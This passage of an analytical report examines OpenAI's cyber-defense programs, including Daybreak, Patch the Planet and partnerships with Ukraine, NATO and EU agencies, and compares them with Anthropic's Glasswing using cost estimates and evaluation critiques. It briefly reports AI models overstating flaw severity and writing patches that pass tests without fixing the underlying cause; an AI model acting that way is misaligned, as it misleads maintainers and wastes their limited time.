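Continuous Vulnerability Management is one control that closely fits these tasks. Organizations that follow it keep a written process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and update their operating systems and other software at least monthly. CIS counts these steps as "essential cyber hygiene", the minimum it recommends for every organization.

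Suppose a county has 400 computers and three IT employees, none of whom works only on security. A network scan lists 1,200 missing updates. At 200 tokens an entry, GPT-6 Sol could process them all for about 50 cents at list price. The model compares the entries with the county's equipment records and finds that 150 concern computers the county has already retired, which an employee confirms. The remaining 1,050 entries involve only 35 different updates, because many machines have the same outdated programs.

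One of the 35 updates fixes a flaw in the server that employees use to log in from home. It goes to the top of the list because anyone on the internet can reach that server and attackers are already exploiting the flaw elsewhere. Another update would require restarting the sheriff's dispatch system, which the county can't do on a Saturday night. A third affects tax software whose supplier has to approve any change. The model can draft the emails and a schedule, but the IT staff still have to get the sheriff and the supplier to agree to a time.

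A trainer could help the county turn this into a monthly routine, with written rules for who approves a restart and what to do if a supplier doesn't answer. OpenAI says it wants the pilot to produce a "repeatable approach" that can expand later. The county would benefit most if the routine still worked after the trainer left and a different employee took over.

OpenAI and CIS haven't said whose staff will provide the hands-on help. The MS-ISAC knows its members' problems, but CIS's chief executive, John Gilligan, said in June that it had fewer people for outreach than before. OpenAI's staff know the models but presumably have less experience with county dispatch systems and water plants.

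Giving each of 50 participants ten hours of help would take 500 hours. Doing the same for all 5,618 organizations that were members in June would take about 56,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 31 people. At $250 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, or 1.4% of the $1 billion. Finding enough people who understand both AI tools and local government may be harder than paying them.

CIS has promised guidance on adopting the tools, lessons learned from the pilot, and recommendations for other governments and infrastructure operators, but has given no date for them. They could help far more organizations than the pilot itself, especially if CIS explains which tasks failed and how many staff hours the successful ones took.

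As of 6 December, neither CIS nor OpenAI appears to have published the pilot's start date, number of participants, training content or interim results. CIS may be withholding participants' names for security reasons, but publishing only the number would carry little risk. If the pilot began on the day it was announced, it is about half finished and will end in early March, when OpenAI also wants recipients to have used the credits. If it began later, participants could still be in training after that date.

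### Meetings and other support

OpenAI has also held meetings with utilities, state and local governments, community banks and others. It says it wants to learn from their work and help them use its tools to strengthen their systems. The second utilities meeting drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, and OpenAI plans to hold more meetings.

The number of states is a poor measure of how much support utilities received. Some utilities operate in several states, so 40 states may represent fewer than 40 companies. OpenAI hasn't said how many utilities attended, how much of the meeting was practical training or whether anyone fixed a vulnerability afterward. A large electric company can send a security specialist to such a meeting, but a village water operator may have nobody to cover the plant for the day.

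OpenAI's training for Daybreak Blue users and its Government Academy also take up staff time. A water system that can't spare anyone may get more from a service that does the work for it. The National Rural Water Association and the hacker collective DEF CON Franklin launched the Water Watch Center in August. It pays security companies to monitor rural utilities for intrusions and advise them, free to the utilities. By 20 November it was helping utilities in 26 states, according to Geller's *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (2026). A monitoring company can tell a utility about an intruder even if nobody there has learned to use an AI model, but it won't clear the utility's backlog of old flaws.

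### What the pilot could show about effectiveness

The mix of participants should make practical obstacles easy to spot. If a city with four security employees sets up Codex in a day and a one-person office gives up, CIS will know without a controlled experiment that the small office needs different instructions.

Measuring how much the pilot improves security would require a more careful design. CIS and OpenAI haven't announced a baseline, a measurement of each participant's security before the pilot. CIS could get one from its Nationwide Cybersecurity Review, in which governments rate themselves each year from 1 to 7. CIS recommends a score of 5. Many participants may already have scores from earlier years. The 2024 review was open from October to February, so if this year's follows the same schedule, governments could also complete it during the pilot.

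Self-assessment scores may not reflect changes in a participant's security. A county that discovers 35 overdue updates may realize that it had rated itself too highly and lower its score, even though it is now safer. Or it may raise its score by having a model write the policies that the review covers, without fixing anything. CIS could supplement the review with measures that are harder to misjudge, such as the share of serious vulnerabilities that a participant fixes within 30 days. A count of flaws found would not show how many were fixed. A count of successful attacks would not be useful over six months, since most participants would probably have none with or without Daybreak.

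Even an accurate before-and-after score wouldn't show that the AI caused an improvement. In May 2026, Tennessee testified to the House Homeland Security Committee that organizations that had spent three years in its statewide effort had improved their overall cybersecurity by 19.2%. That is about 6% a year, or 3% in six months. If pilot participants improved by 3% on a similar measure, they would only have kept pace with the Tennessee organizations.

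Governments that volunteer for the pilot may also differ from those that don't. Organizations with at least two years in the national review scored 23% higher than first-time participants, according to *Nationwide Cybersecurity Review Sees Record Participation, Highlights Key Challenges* from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). CIS presents this as a sign that participating helps, which may be partly true, but well-run IT offices are also more likely to complete the survey every year. Such offices might volunteer for an AI pilot too, and they would probably have improved without it.

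A comparison group would help with both problems, but CIS and OpenAI haven't announced one. They could create one without turning anyone away. If 60 governments applied, CIS could randomly choose 30 to start immediately and have the other 30 wait six months. Any difference between the groups after those six months would be much easier to attribute to the pilot.

But with 30 governments in each group, CIS could reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose the share of serious vulnerabilities fixed within 30 days typically varies by 20 percentage points from one government to another. The two groups would have to differ by about 15 points for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

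This comparison would also measure the combined effect of Daybreak access, training and personal help. Three overworked IT employees may well fix more flaws simply because an expert calls them every week. To find out how much the AI adds, CIS would need another group that gets the same training and calls without Daybreak. That matters for expansion because extending expert help to thousands of governments would cost much more than extending model access.

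CIS and OpenAI haven't named an outside evaluator. They are running the pilot together, and OpenAI lists CIS among the signatories of the August letter that urged organizations to adopt AI for defense. CIS is also trying to win back members, which a successful AI program could help it do. CIS and OpenAI haven't said whether OpenAI is paying for CIS's work on the pilot. However, CIS is a nonprofit with a reputation to protect, and its members would notice if it recommended tools that wasted their time.

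A university or government auditor could evaluate the results without publishing any participant's weaknesses. CIS would have to give the evaluator figures for each participant, including governments that drop out. If the evaluator counted only the governments that finished, the pilot would look most successful in places with enough staff to complete it.

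## Open-source maintainers and Patch the Planet

Even a county that installs every update on time depends on the open-source maintainers who write the updates for much of the code in its servers and websites. These maintainers look after software that anyone can use, copy and change for free. Employers pay some of them for this work, but many do it in their spare time. In *Patch the Planet*, a post for the security company HackerOne, Sherrets and Singh write that maintainers are too often a handful of volunteers with no time or budget to sort through the reports they receive.

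Programmers who need to compress files or record errors usually add a library of ready-made code instead of writing their own, so a popular library can end up in thousands of products. *OpenAI хоче знаходити та виправляти помилки у відкритому коді* (Сизов, 2026) gives the example of log4j, a library that Java programs use to record their activity. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker could take over a server by getting log4j to record a specially written line of text, such as a fake username entered on a login page. The maintainers released fixes that month, but thousands of organizations then had to find out which of their products contained log4j and wait for each supplier's update.

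### Two routes to help

Maintainers can apply for subsidized Daybreak access through the same form that water utilities use. They are on OpenAI's priority list, but OpenAI hasn't published detailed criteria for independent projects, such as how widely used a project must be or whether one with no legal organization behind it can receive credits. The "Know Your Business" check makes little sense for a project run by three volunteers in different countries. They would probably have to apply as individuals, and they would have to do the security work themselves.

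OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits on 22 June, ten weeks before the $1 billion pledge. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the program's costs count toward that sum. Each open-source project that Trail of Bits selects gets one of the firm's engineers for a week, patches for some of the flaws the engineer finds, and six months of ChatGPT Pro with conditional access to Codex Security. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) also lists API credits for developing the software and preparing releases.

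OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* describes a separate $1 million fund through which maintainers can also ask for credits and ChatGPT Pro, but the fund doesn't provide an engineer.

### How Patch the Planet works

Each project begins with a conversation in which the maintainers tell the engineers which parts of the code earlier reviews covered, which parts nobody has examined closely, and what kind of help they want.

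The engineers then use OpenAI's models to search for flaws. One method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it crash or misbehave. Setting it up for a library takes a lot of custom code. For zlib, a widely used compression library, GPT-5.5 Cyber built the whole setup in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that its engineers would have needed at least several weeks.

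Another method starts from the public record of old vulnerabilities. If programmers once forgot to check the length of a file name, they may have made the same mistake elsewhere, so agents look for similar code. Other agents try to reject each result as a false alarm or a duplicate, and the engineers examine what remains. The engineers also feed the same input to different programs that are supposed to follow the same standard. If the programs respond differently, at least one may have a bug.

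OpenAI says an engineer reviewed every security finding before it went to a maintainer. The engineer reproduced the problem, removed duplicates, reassessed the severity and compared the finding with the project's threat model, which describes the attacks the project tries to prevent. For example, if a program crashes when its administrator gives it a broken settings file, that is a bug, but it may not be a vulnerability, because the administrator could already switch the program off.

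If the flaw is real, the engineer prepares and tests a patch in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide whether to accept it and when to tell the public.

### Disclosing the PHP flaws

Publishing a fix too early can expose everyone who has not installed it. This was a serious risk with two vulnerabilities in PHP, an open-source language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Calif, an OpenAI partner, found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found both. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October describes a two-month response in which PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections.

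OpenAI used this experience to propose a procedure for handling critical flaws, which *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) divides into five stages. The maintainers and a few partners first confirm the flaw, write a fix and use frontier models to look for ways around it. They then give a head start to organizations that can protect many others, such as hosting providers and makers of web filters. Government agencies come next, followed by a wider group of distributors and operators. After the public release, the responders help people install the patch. The maintainers have the final say on who hears early.

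Each new participant could leak the flaw, and an outsider could discover it during the wait, as Wiz did. But a shorter wait would leave hosting companies less time to prepare, and a town with a PHP website probably relies on its hosting company to install the fix. OpenAI is still asking for advice on how long the wait should be and how to repair old versions that no longer get security updates. The invented utility's 2013 billing portal could easily depend on such a version.

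### Projects and results

The initial participating projects included the Python and Go programming languages and cURL, which programs use to transfer data over the internet. OpenAI also named pyca/cryptography, an encryption library for Python; Sigstore, which helps people check where software came from; NATS Server; aiohttp; freenginx; and the python.org website.

In the first week, engineers filed 51 issues and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By early November the firm was reviewing 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues, of which 1,376 still had no patch. It had written patches for the other 679, and the projects had accepted 472 of those.

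That is an average of about 29 issues and between six and seven accepted patches per codebase. The totals don't distinguish serious vulnerabilities from minor ones, and some of the issues may be ordinary bugs, so it is unclear how much the 472 patches have improved security.

### Faster to find than to fix

Two thirds of the reported issues had no patch, even though Trail of Bits had committed its entire security research organization to the initial effort. Critics of AI bug hunting expect the problem to get worse, because models will keep finding flaws faster than volunteers can fix them. The best public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's comparable program. Anthropic keeps a ledger of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software, and publishes the details once maintainers have had time to respond.

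On 9 November the security company VulnCheck published a harsh review of that ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 217 of the valid entries were marked fixed, another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers and 193 had yet to be sent. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counted only 15 new fixes since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in the same period.

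Some of this criticism is unfair. Most of Anthropic's 37,966 findings are candidates that no person has checked, so maintainers have had no chance to fix them. Anthropic (2026) also reports that maintainers have released patches for 629 reported flaws, almost three times VulnCheck's figure of 217. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the higher figure includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report, while VulnCheck relied on the status shown in the ledger. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products below its reviews.

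Fixes also continued. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic was reporting 421 patched flaws. By November, that figure had risen by 208.

But the number of flaws reported to maintainers rose by about 2,800 over the same period, or roughly 13 for every new patch. Many of those reports were only weeks old in November, so the ratio should improve somewhat, but it would have to improve enormously for maintainers to catch up.

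| | Patch the Planet, early November | Project Glasswing, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 72 codebases | 680 projects |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,055 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 472 patches accepted (23%) | 629 patches released (12%), with 217 marked fixed in the ledger (4%) |
| Reported without outside review | None, according to OpenAI | 3,225 |

Patch the Planet has the higher rate, but the comparison is rough. Its figures may include simpler bugs, and it works with maintainers who asked for help. A project can also accept a patch weeks before releasing a version that includes it.

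### What maintainers say

In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads cURL, examined five findings from Anthropic's Mythos model that were labeled confirmed. Only one was a vulnerability, and it was minor. In November he reported on another 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine still awaited a decision.

VulnCheck used those results to question Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real. That rate covers only the 6,376 findings outside security firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. The cURL reports apparently came through OSS Scanner, a free service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Anthropic admits in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it doesn't have enough people to validate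 everything its models find.

Some maintainers asked for unchecked findings, so Anthropic didn't impose all of this work on them. But it also made mistakes that wasted maintainers' time. Anthropic acknowledges in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many findings it had reported duplicated its own earlier ones. Claude also overstates how dangerous flaws are. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

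The volume of reports has already changed how cURL handles them. Since 26 October, the project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. The reason, as quoted by Cornelißen, is an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Maintainers no longer have to handle these flaws in secret, but attackers can read about them before there is a fix.

Other maintainers are more positive. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes scanning many PHP projects and receiving only one negative reaction, although avoiding false positives was difficult. Participants in Patch the Planet praised its reports for being accurate and easy to reproduce. One project learned of nine new vulnerabilities in four days, despite a professional audit the year before and a stream of AI-written reports from strangers. But Trail of Bits chose which comments to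 publish, and it doesn't appear to have said how many of its reports maintainers rejected.

### Expert review and ready-made patches

Expert review filters out false alarms quite well. If an engineer had checked Stenberg's 34 reports against cURL's threat model, most of the 19 mistaken ones would probably never have reached him. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that checks every finding and attaches proof before reporting it. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That rate is much higher than either large program's, but it covers only 15 projects and is self-reported.

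Checking takes skilled labor, which is also in short supply. Сизов doubted in June that Patch the Planet had a clear plan for growing. Cost alone need not prevent that growth. Sending an engineer for a week to each of the 680 projects in Anthropic's count would take about 14 engineers working for a year and, at $250 an hour, cost $6.8 million, less than 1% of OpenAI's pledge. Finding 14 people with the right skills is harder than paying them, and one week per project has so far left most of the issues without a patch.

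A good patch saves the maintainer more time than a report does. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely blocked every known route of attack without changing something else in the program. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause.

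Those vulnerabilities were unusually hard, and newer models may do better. The researchers, who work for the password company 1Password, concluded that models still need oversight from engineers who know the code. Patch the Planet provides part of that oversight, and one participant said its patches needed only minor changes. But a visiting engineer leaves after a week, so the maintainers, who have to look after the code for years, still need to read each patch before they accept it. In early November, 207 finished patches were waiting for projects to accept them.

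### Who pays for the maintainers' time

Credits and ChatGPT Pro don't pay volunteers for their time. The average codebase in Patch the Planet has about 19 unpatched issues. If each took four hours to fix, test and release, all 19 would take 76 hours, or about 15 weeks for a volunteer with five free hours a week. The models could find more issues in that time.

Paying maintainers $100 an hour to clear the backlog in all 72 codebases would cost about $550,000, or 0.055% of the $1 billion pledge. The four-hour estimate is a guess, but even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost about $5.5 million, or 0.55% of the pledge. OpenAI has not published how much of its earlier $17 million commitment to open-source security, if any, was paid to maintainers in cash.

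Maintainers can reduce the 76 hours by using credits to draft patches or sort duplicate reports. Trail of Bits has built tools for both tasks, and projects can keep using them after its engineer leaves. The remaining hours are unpaid unless an employer or donor pays for them.

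## Ukraine, NATO and other partners abroad

A patch to PHP protects websites in every country, but a foreign agency that wants to use Daybreak needs OpenAI's approval and a way to pay. On 3 September OpenAI said it intended to "expand this model to partner countries" within weeks. It did not name the countries or say whether foreign organizations would apply individually, as American ones do.

Twenty days later OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government. By mid-November it was also publicizing work by NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. The offer to Ukraine most closely matches OpenAI's pledge because it came afterward, is reportedly free and protects civilian services. Some of the other partners had been using the models for months.

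| Partner | First known access | Price | Part of the $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's government | Offered on 23 September | Free, according to the BBC | Plausible, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it |
| NATO's core institutions | Start date unclear; OpenAI described the work on 17 November | Unclear | Presented as Daybreak access |
| ENISA | Before 23 September | Unclear | Presented as Daybreak access |
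| CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team | July 2026 | Unclear | Access began before the pledge |
| French and German national agencies | By 23 September | Unclear | Presented as Daybreak access |

A foreign agency that pays full price for Daybreak is an ordinary customer, so its use of the product doesn't show whether a small water company abroad can get help. OpenAI has had such foreign customers and contacts for some time. UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*, which relays an Axios story, describes closed briefings on an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for US officials and representatives of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 50 government officials attended one such event in Washington. The BBC reported that British banks and some European companies have also used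 OpenAI's most advanced cyber models, but a large bank hardly fits what OpenAI means by a frontline defender.

### Ukraine

Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and Dmytro Kushneruk, Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco, announced the offer to Ukraine on 23 September on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. OpenAI said it would work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to help defend civilian infrastructure, and would give Ukrainian teams tools to find software vulnerabilities and to develop and test fixes more quickly.

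*OpenAI opens its Daybreak cyber defence programme to Ukraine* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that Ukraine pays nothing and that the deal includes GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is one of the mainline models in Daybreak Blue, so Ukraine seems to have the ordinary tier. Neither OpenAI nor the BBC appears to have mentioned a Red model. Blue is enough for reviewing a hospital's booking system or checking a patch. It would be less useful to a specialist who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw in power-grid software is dangerous, because Sol refuses nearly all such requests even in Blue.

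Any customer can buy GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard refusals, so much of Ukraine's benefit may be the money it saves. At the late November list price, using the model for the hypothetical review of 500,000 lines of code would cost about $140. Reviewing 1,000 such systems would cost about $140,000, which is little for a government but may be a lot for a regional hospital. If OpenAI does count Ukraine's use toward the $1 billion, even a large national effort to check old code might account for very little of it.

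In the United States, a utility applies to OpenAI for its own access. In Ukraine, OpenAI is working through a ministry, and ordinary Daybreak customers are not allowed to share their access with outsiders. A ministry team could examine a power company's code with the company's permission, or OpenAI could approve the company separately. OpenAI does not appear to have explained which arrangement it uses, or whether a hospital outside the government can ask for help.

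Civilian and military defense are also hard to separate in a country at war. The same electricity grid supplies hospitals and army bases, so a repair to its control software protects both. The limit is easier to apply to the systems that Ukrainian teams examine than to the people who benefit. Searching Russian networks for weaknesses would break Daybreak's permission rule in any case.

CERT-UA, Ukraine's national cyber incident response team, handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, or about 16 a day. They included attacks on hospital systems, the energy sector and telecommunications. Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, welcomed anything that strengthens a capable but overloaded team.

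It is much less clear how many of those incidents a tool like Daybreak could have prevented. Some intruders enter through an unpatched flaw, and a model that finds the flaw first can keep them out. Others trick an employee into giving up a password, which reviewing the software's code would not stop. Daybreak can still help afterward by studying the suspicious login or the malicious program the intruder left behind. A change in the yearly number of incidents would be poor evidence of whether Daybreak prevents them, because that number depends heavily on how often Russia attacks.

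*NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by 17 November the Ministry of Digital Transformation was using Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure. Neither the ministry nor OpenAI appears to have published how many teams have access, how much they use it or what they have fixed. Ukraine has good reason to keep the details from Russia, though a rough count of repaired flaws would reveal little.

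### NATO's 300 billion tokens a month

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, NATO's core institutions get the models through the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) and use them to defend the alliance's networks. OpenAI describes them only as "advanced cybersecurity models". It puts NATO's monthly use at "up to 300 billion" tokens, a "raw" count that includes input and output, but gives no figure for results.

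"Up to" means the figure is a peak, and NATO may use far less in a typical month. OpenAI did not say what period the figure covers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) pointed out. "Raw" probably means that OpenAI counted cached tokens in full, although it charges far less for them.

Most of NATO's 300 billion tokens a month must come from agents or other automated work, such as scanning code. An analyst who asks a model 100 questions a day for 20 working days, with each question and answer taking 10,000 tokens, would use 20 million tokens a month. NATO would need 15,000 such analysts to reach 300 billion.

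The cost is harder to estimate because it depends on which models NATO uses and how much of the text they reread. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) suggests from its headline that NATO has access to one of the expensive models, but OpenAI's own wording is less specific. The table shows what 300 billion tokens would cost at OpenAI's list prices in late November.

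| Mix of tokens | With GPT-6 Sol | With GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cached, as in the imagined code review | $350,000 | $3.5 million |
| Four input tokens for each output token, no caching | $1.1 million | $10.8 million |

The same token count could thus be worth 30 times as much in one case as in another. Even at the highest figure, which assumes GPT-6 Cyber prices without caching, using the pledged $1 billion in six months would take more than 15 users, each using as many tokens every month as NATO did in its peak month. At the lowest figure, it would take nearly 480 such users.

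A token count also can't show whether the work was useful. An agent that keeps repeating a failed test can use as many tokens as one that finds a serious flaw, and a better model may need fewer tokens for the same job. To judge how much the models helped NATO, an outsider would need to know how many vulnerabilities its staff confirmed and fixed, and how long that work would have taken without the models.

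Dylan Browne, who runs the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), said that the agency would learn about token consumption and "the underlying economics of AI models" from wider use, and that this would help it control costs, compare competing products and decide what to buy. NATO seems to regard OpenAI as one of several possible suppliers. It is unclear whether NATO currently pays list price, gets a discount or uses the models for free.

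Specialists from NATO members also tried Daybreak at Crossed Swords, an exercise held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training center, organized it. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (2026) reports that participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight. Tucker adds that OpenAI helped them.

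"Cyber operations" is a broader term than defense and can include breaking into an opponent's computers. In an exercise, both sides agree to the attacks, so this need not conflict with Daybreak's rule about permission. The participants were trained specialists with help from a company's engineers, and they were not protecting real hospitals or power stations that week, so their experience is a poor guide to how an understaffed agency would cope. The exercise does not appear to have produced scores or comparisons with teams that worked without AI.

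### Flaws found by ENISA and CERT Polska

European agencies have published more about what they found. ENISA used OpenAI's models to identify four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are now available for all four. The agency had finished this work by 23 September, when OpenAI mentioned it in connection with the Ukrainian offer. A complete set of fixes is unusual. In Patch the Planet, two thirds of the reported issues still had no patch in early November, though four flaws are presumably easier to follow through to a fix than 2,000.

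CERT Polska's researchers used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment. A router passes traffic between an organization's computers and the internet, so an attacker who controls one may be able to redirect that traffic or reach the machines behind it. The researchers directed the search and checked the models' findings on real systems. MikroTik then released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they worked.

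Mills (2026), in *OpenAI and NASK Sign AI Safety Partnership*, dates the discovery to September and calls all six flaws critical. Mills writes that MikroTik fixed the flaws before anyone exploited them, but Zorz writes that the fixes stop "the attacks it [CERT Polska] had seen", which could mean real attacks or CERT Polska's own tests. If attackers were already using the flaws, owners of these routers should check for earlier intrusions as well as install the update.

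These fixes also help people outside Poland. A small company in another country can install the RouterOS update without applying to OpenAI or knowing that an AI model was involved. This is a strong argument for giving national agencies with skilled researchers access, even if other defenders are poorer. But someone still has to update each router, and owners often forget about them for years.

CERT Polska's success did not come from the $1 billion program, because its access began in July, before the program existed. CERT Polska is part of NASK, a Polish national research institute that signed a separate agreement with OpenAI on 23 October to study AI safety and security. OpenAI has similar partnerships with the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These partnerships are for research and do not promise subsidized access to organizations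 such as Polish water companies.

### The review of 27 software projects

In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, reported on a larger test. They reviewed 27 software projects using frontier models from several companies, including OpenAI, and tools such as a security plug-in for Codex. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed that 95% were real.

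Ninety-five percent of 88 is about 84, so the maintainers rejected about four, a very low rate of false alarms. By comparison, when Daniel Stenberg assessed 34 reports from Anthropic about cURL, 19 were not vulnerabilities. This comparison may make the European review look better than it was, because Stenberg counted only vulnerabilities, whereas a "real issue" could include an ordinary bug or a minor weakness. But the maintainers know the code and gain nothing by agreeing with ENISA, so their judgment is better evidence than a rating from the model itself or a supplier.

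The 95% applies only to issues that maintainers assessed. Suppose the models had flagged 200 issues and maintainers had assessed 88. The true rate could then be anywhere from 42%, if all the others were false alarms, to 98%, if they were all real. The reviewers may also have removed weak findings before contacting anyone. That would be good practice, but the rate would then reflect the reviewers' filtering as well as the models' accuracy. A fuller account would give the number of issues at each stage, from the models' first list to the released fixes.

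A high confirmation rate doesn't show that the models found most of the flaws, either. If the 27 projects contained 1,000 flaws, nearly every reported flaw could be real and more than 900 could still be undiscovered. Researchers could measure the share found by planting known flaws in copies of the software and counting how many the models find, or by having human specialists search the same code independently.

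The combined figure also doesn't show which company's model did best, because ENISA and CERT-EU used several models and the 95% covers all of them. OpenAI can fairly cite the review as evidence that frontier models are useful to defenders, but it is much weaker evidence that an agency should choose OpenAI over its competitors.

The review tested source code, not live applications, according to a report in The Defiant that Fox and Lion cite. A model that reads source code can detect that a program fails to check a password, but not that an administrator never changed the default password, that an old test server is still online, or that a firewall in front of the program would block an attack. A source code review can therefore exaggerate some dangers and overlook others. It would probably have missed the weakness behind July's attacks on American water systems, which lay in how utilities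 had connected and configured their controllers.

Source code is still a sensible place to start for agencies that depend on widely used software. They can examine a copy without disrupting a public service, and one fix can protect every organization that installs it. The 27 projects yielded about three confirmed issues each. Whether that made EU institutions noticeably safer depends on how serious the issues were and how quickly the institutions installed the fixes.

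### Dependence on an American supplier

A European ministry that comes to rely on Daybreak could lose it if the U.S. government orders OpenAI to stop serving foreign governments, a risk that American towns don't face. This might happen during a diplomatic dispute or in the middle of an attack. Like American users, the ministry also faces the risk that OpenAI will raise its prices or change its rules.

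The European Commission is working with ENISA on a blueprint for how AI developers should give European organizations access to advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*. The blueprint, due by the end of 2026, is to include "contingency measures" in case a developer or a non-EU government restricts or withdraws access, and a simpler way for eligible organizations to obtain access. The Commission also wants criteria by 2027 for independent evaluators who could test frontier models before release, so that Europeans don't have to rely on developers' own results.

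Relying on OpenAI can also mean sharing information with it. Commenting on the Ukrainian deal in the BBC's report, Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, said that big technology companies have long supported Ukraine, partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return. Russia attacks Ukrainian systems every day, and a company that watches how defenders respond could learn things it can't learn in a laboratory. Ukraine may consider that a fair exchange for free access. But a government should know what it is giving up, since its sessions could reveal flaws that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI does not appear to have published the data terms for Ukraine.

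One reply is that governments can use several suppliers. MacColl noted that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, including Google. ENISA has joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing and can use the company's Mythos model for defensive work, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, which relies on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. An agency that can run the same task on two companies' models has more bargaining power if one raises its price. The Commission is also exploring joint funding or procurement with EU member states, which would let small countries negotiate together.

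This protects Europeans from a company more than from a government. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, so one US government decision could affect all three. A European agency that also wants protection from such a decision needs a model it can run on its own computers.

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that an agency has already downloaded. In July, ENISA expected open-weight models to become about as capable as frontier models within 9 to 12 months, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026). That would be between April and July 2027. Epoch AI later measured a gap of six to seven months, which suggests that ENISA may have slightly overestimated the time needed.

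The agency would still have to buy the hardware, and GLM-5.3, which did so well in Epoch AI's comparison, comes from China. A European government might hesitate to trust its analysis of sensitive code, even on a computer with no outside connection. The agency would also be defending itself with last year's capabilities while attackers used the same ones. Such a model could still be quite good as a fallback for routine work. An agency can prepare by keeping its test environments, scripts and records in a form that works with any model, and by trying the fallback before it needs it.

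Ukraine would be more exposed to attacks if it waited for an open-weight equivalent to avoid dependence. At last year's rate, CERT-UA would handle about 4,500 incidents in nine months. Baker argued for the offer on the grounds that Ukraine "is already on the front line, and its defenders need support now", and she seems right on this point. Ukraine can use free access to repair old software now and keep those repairs if the access ends.
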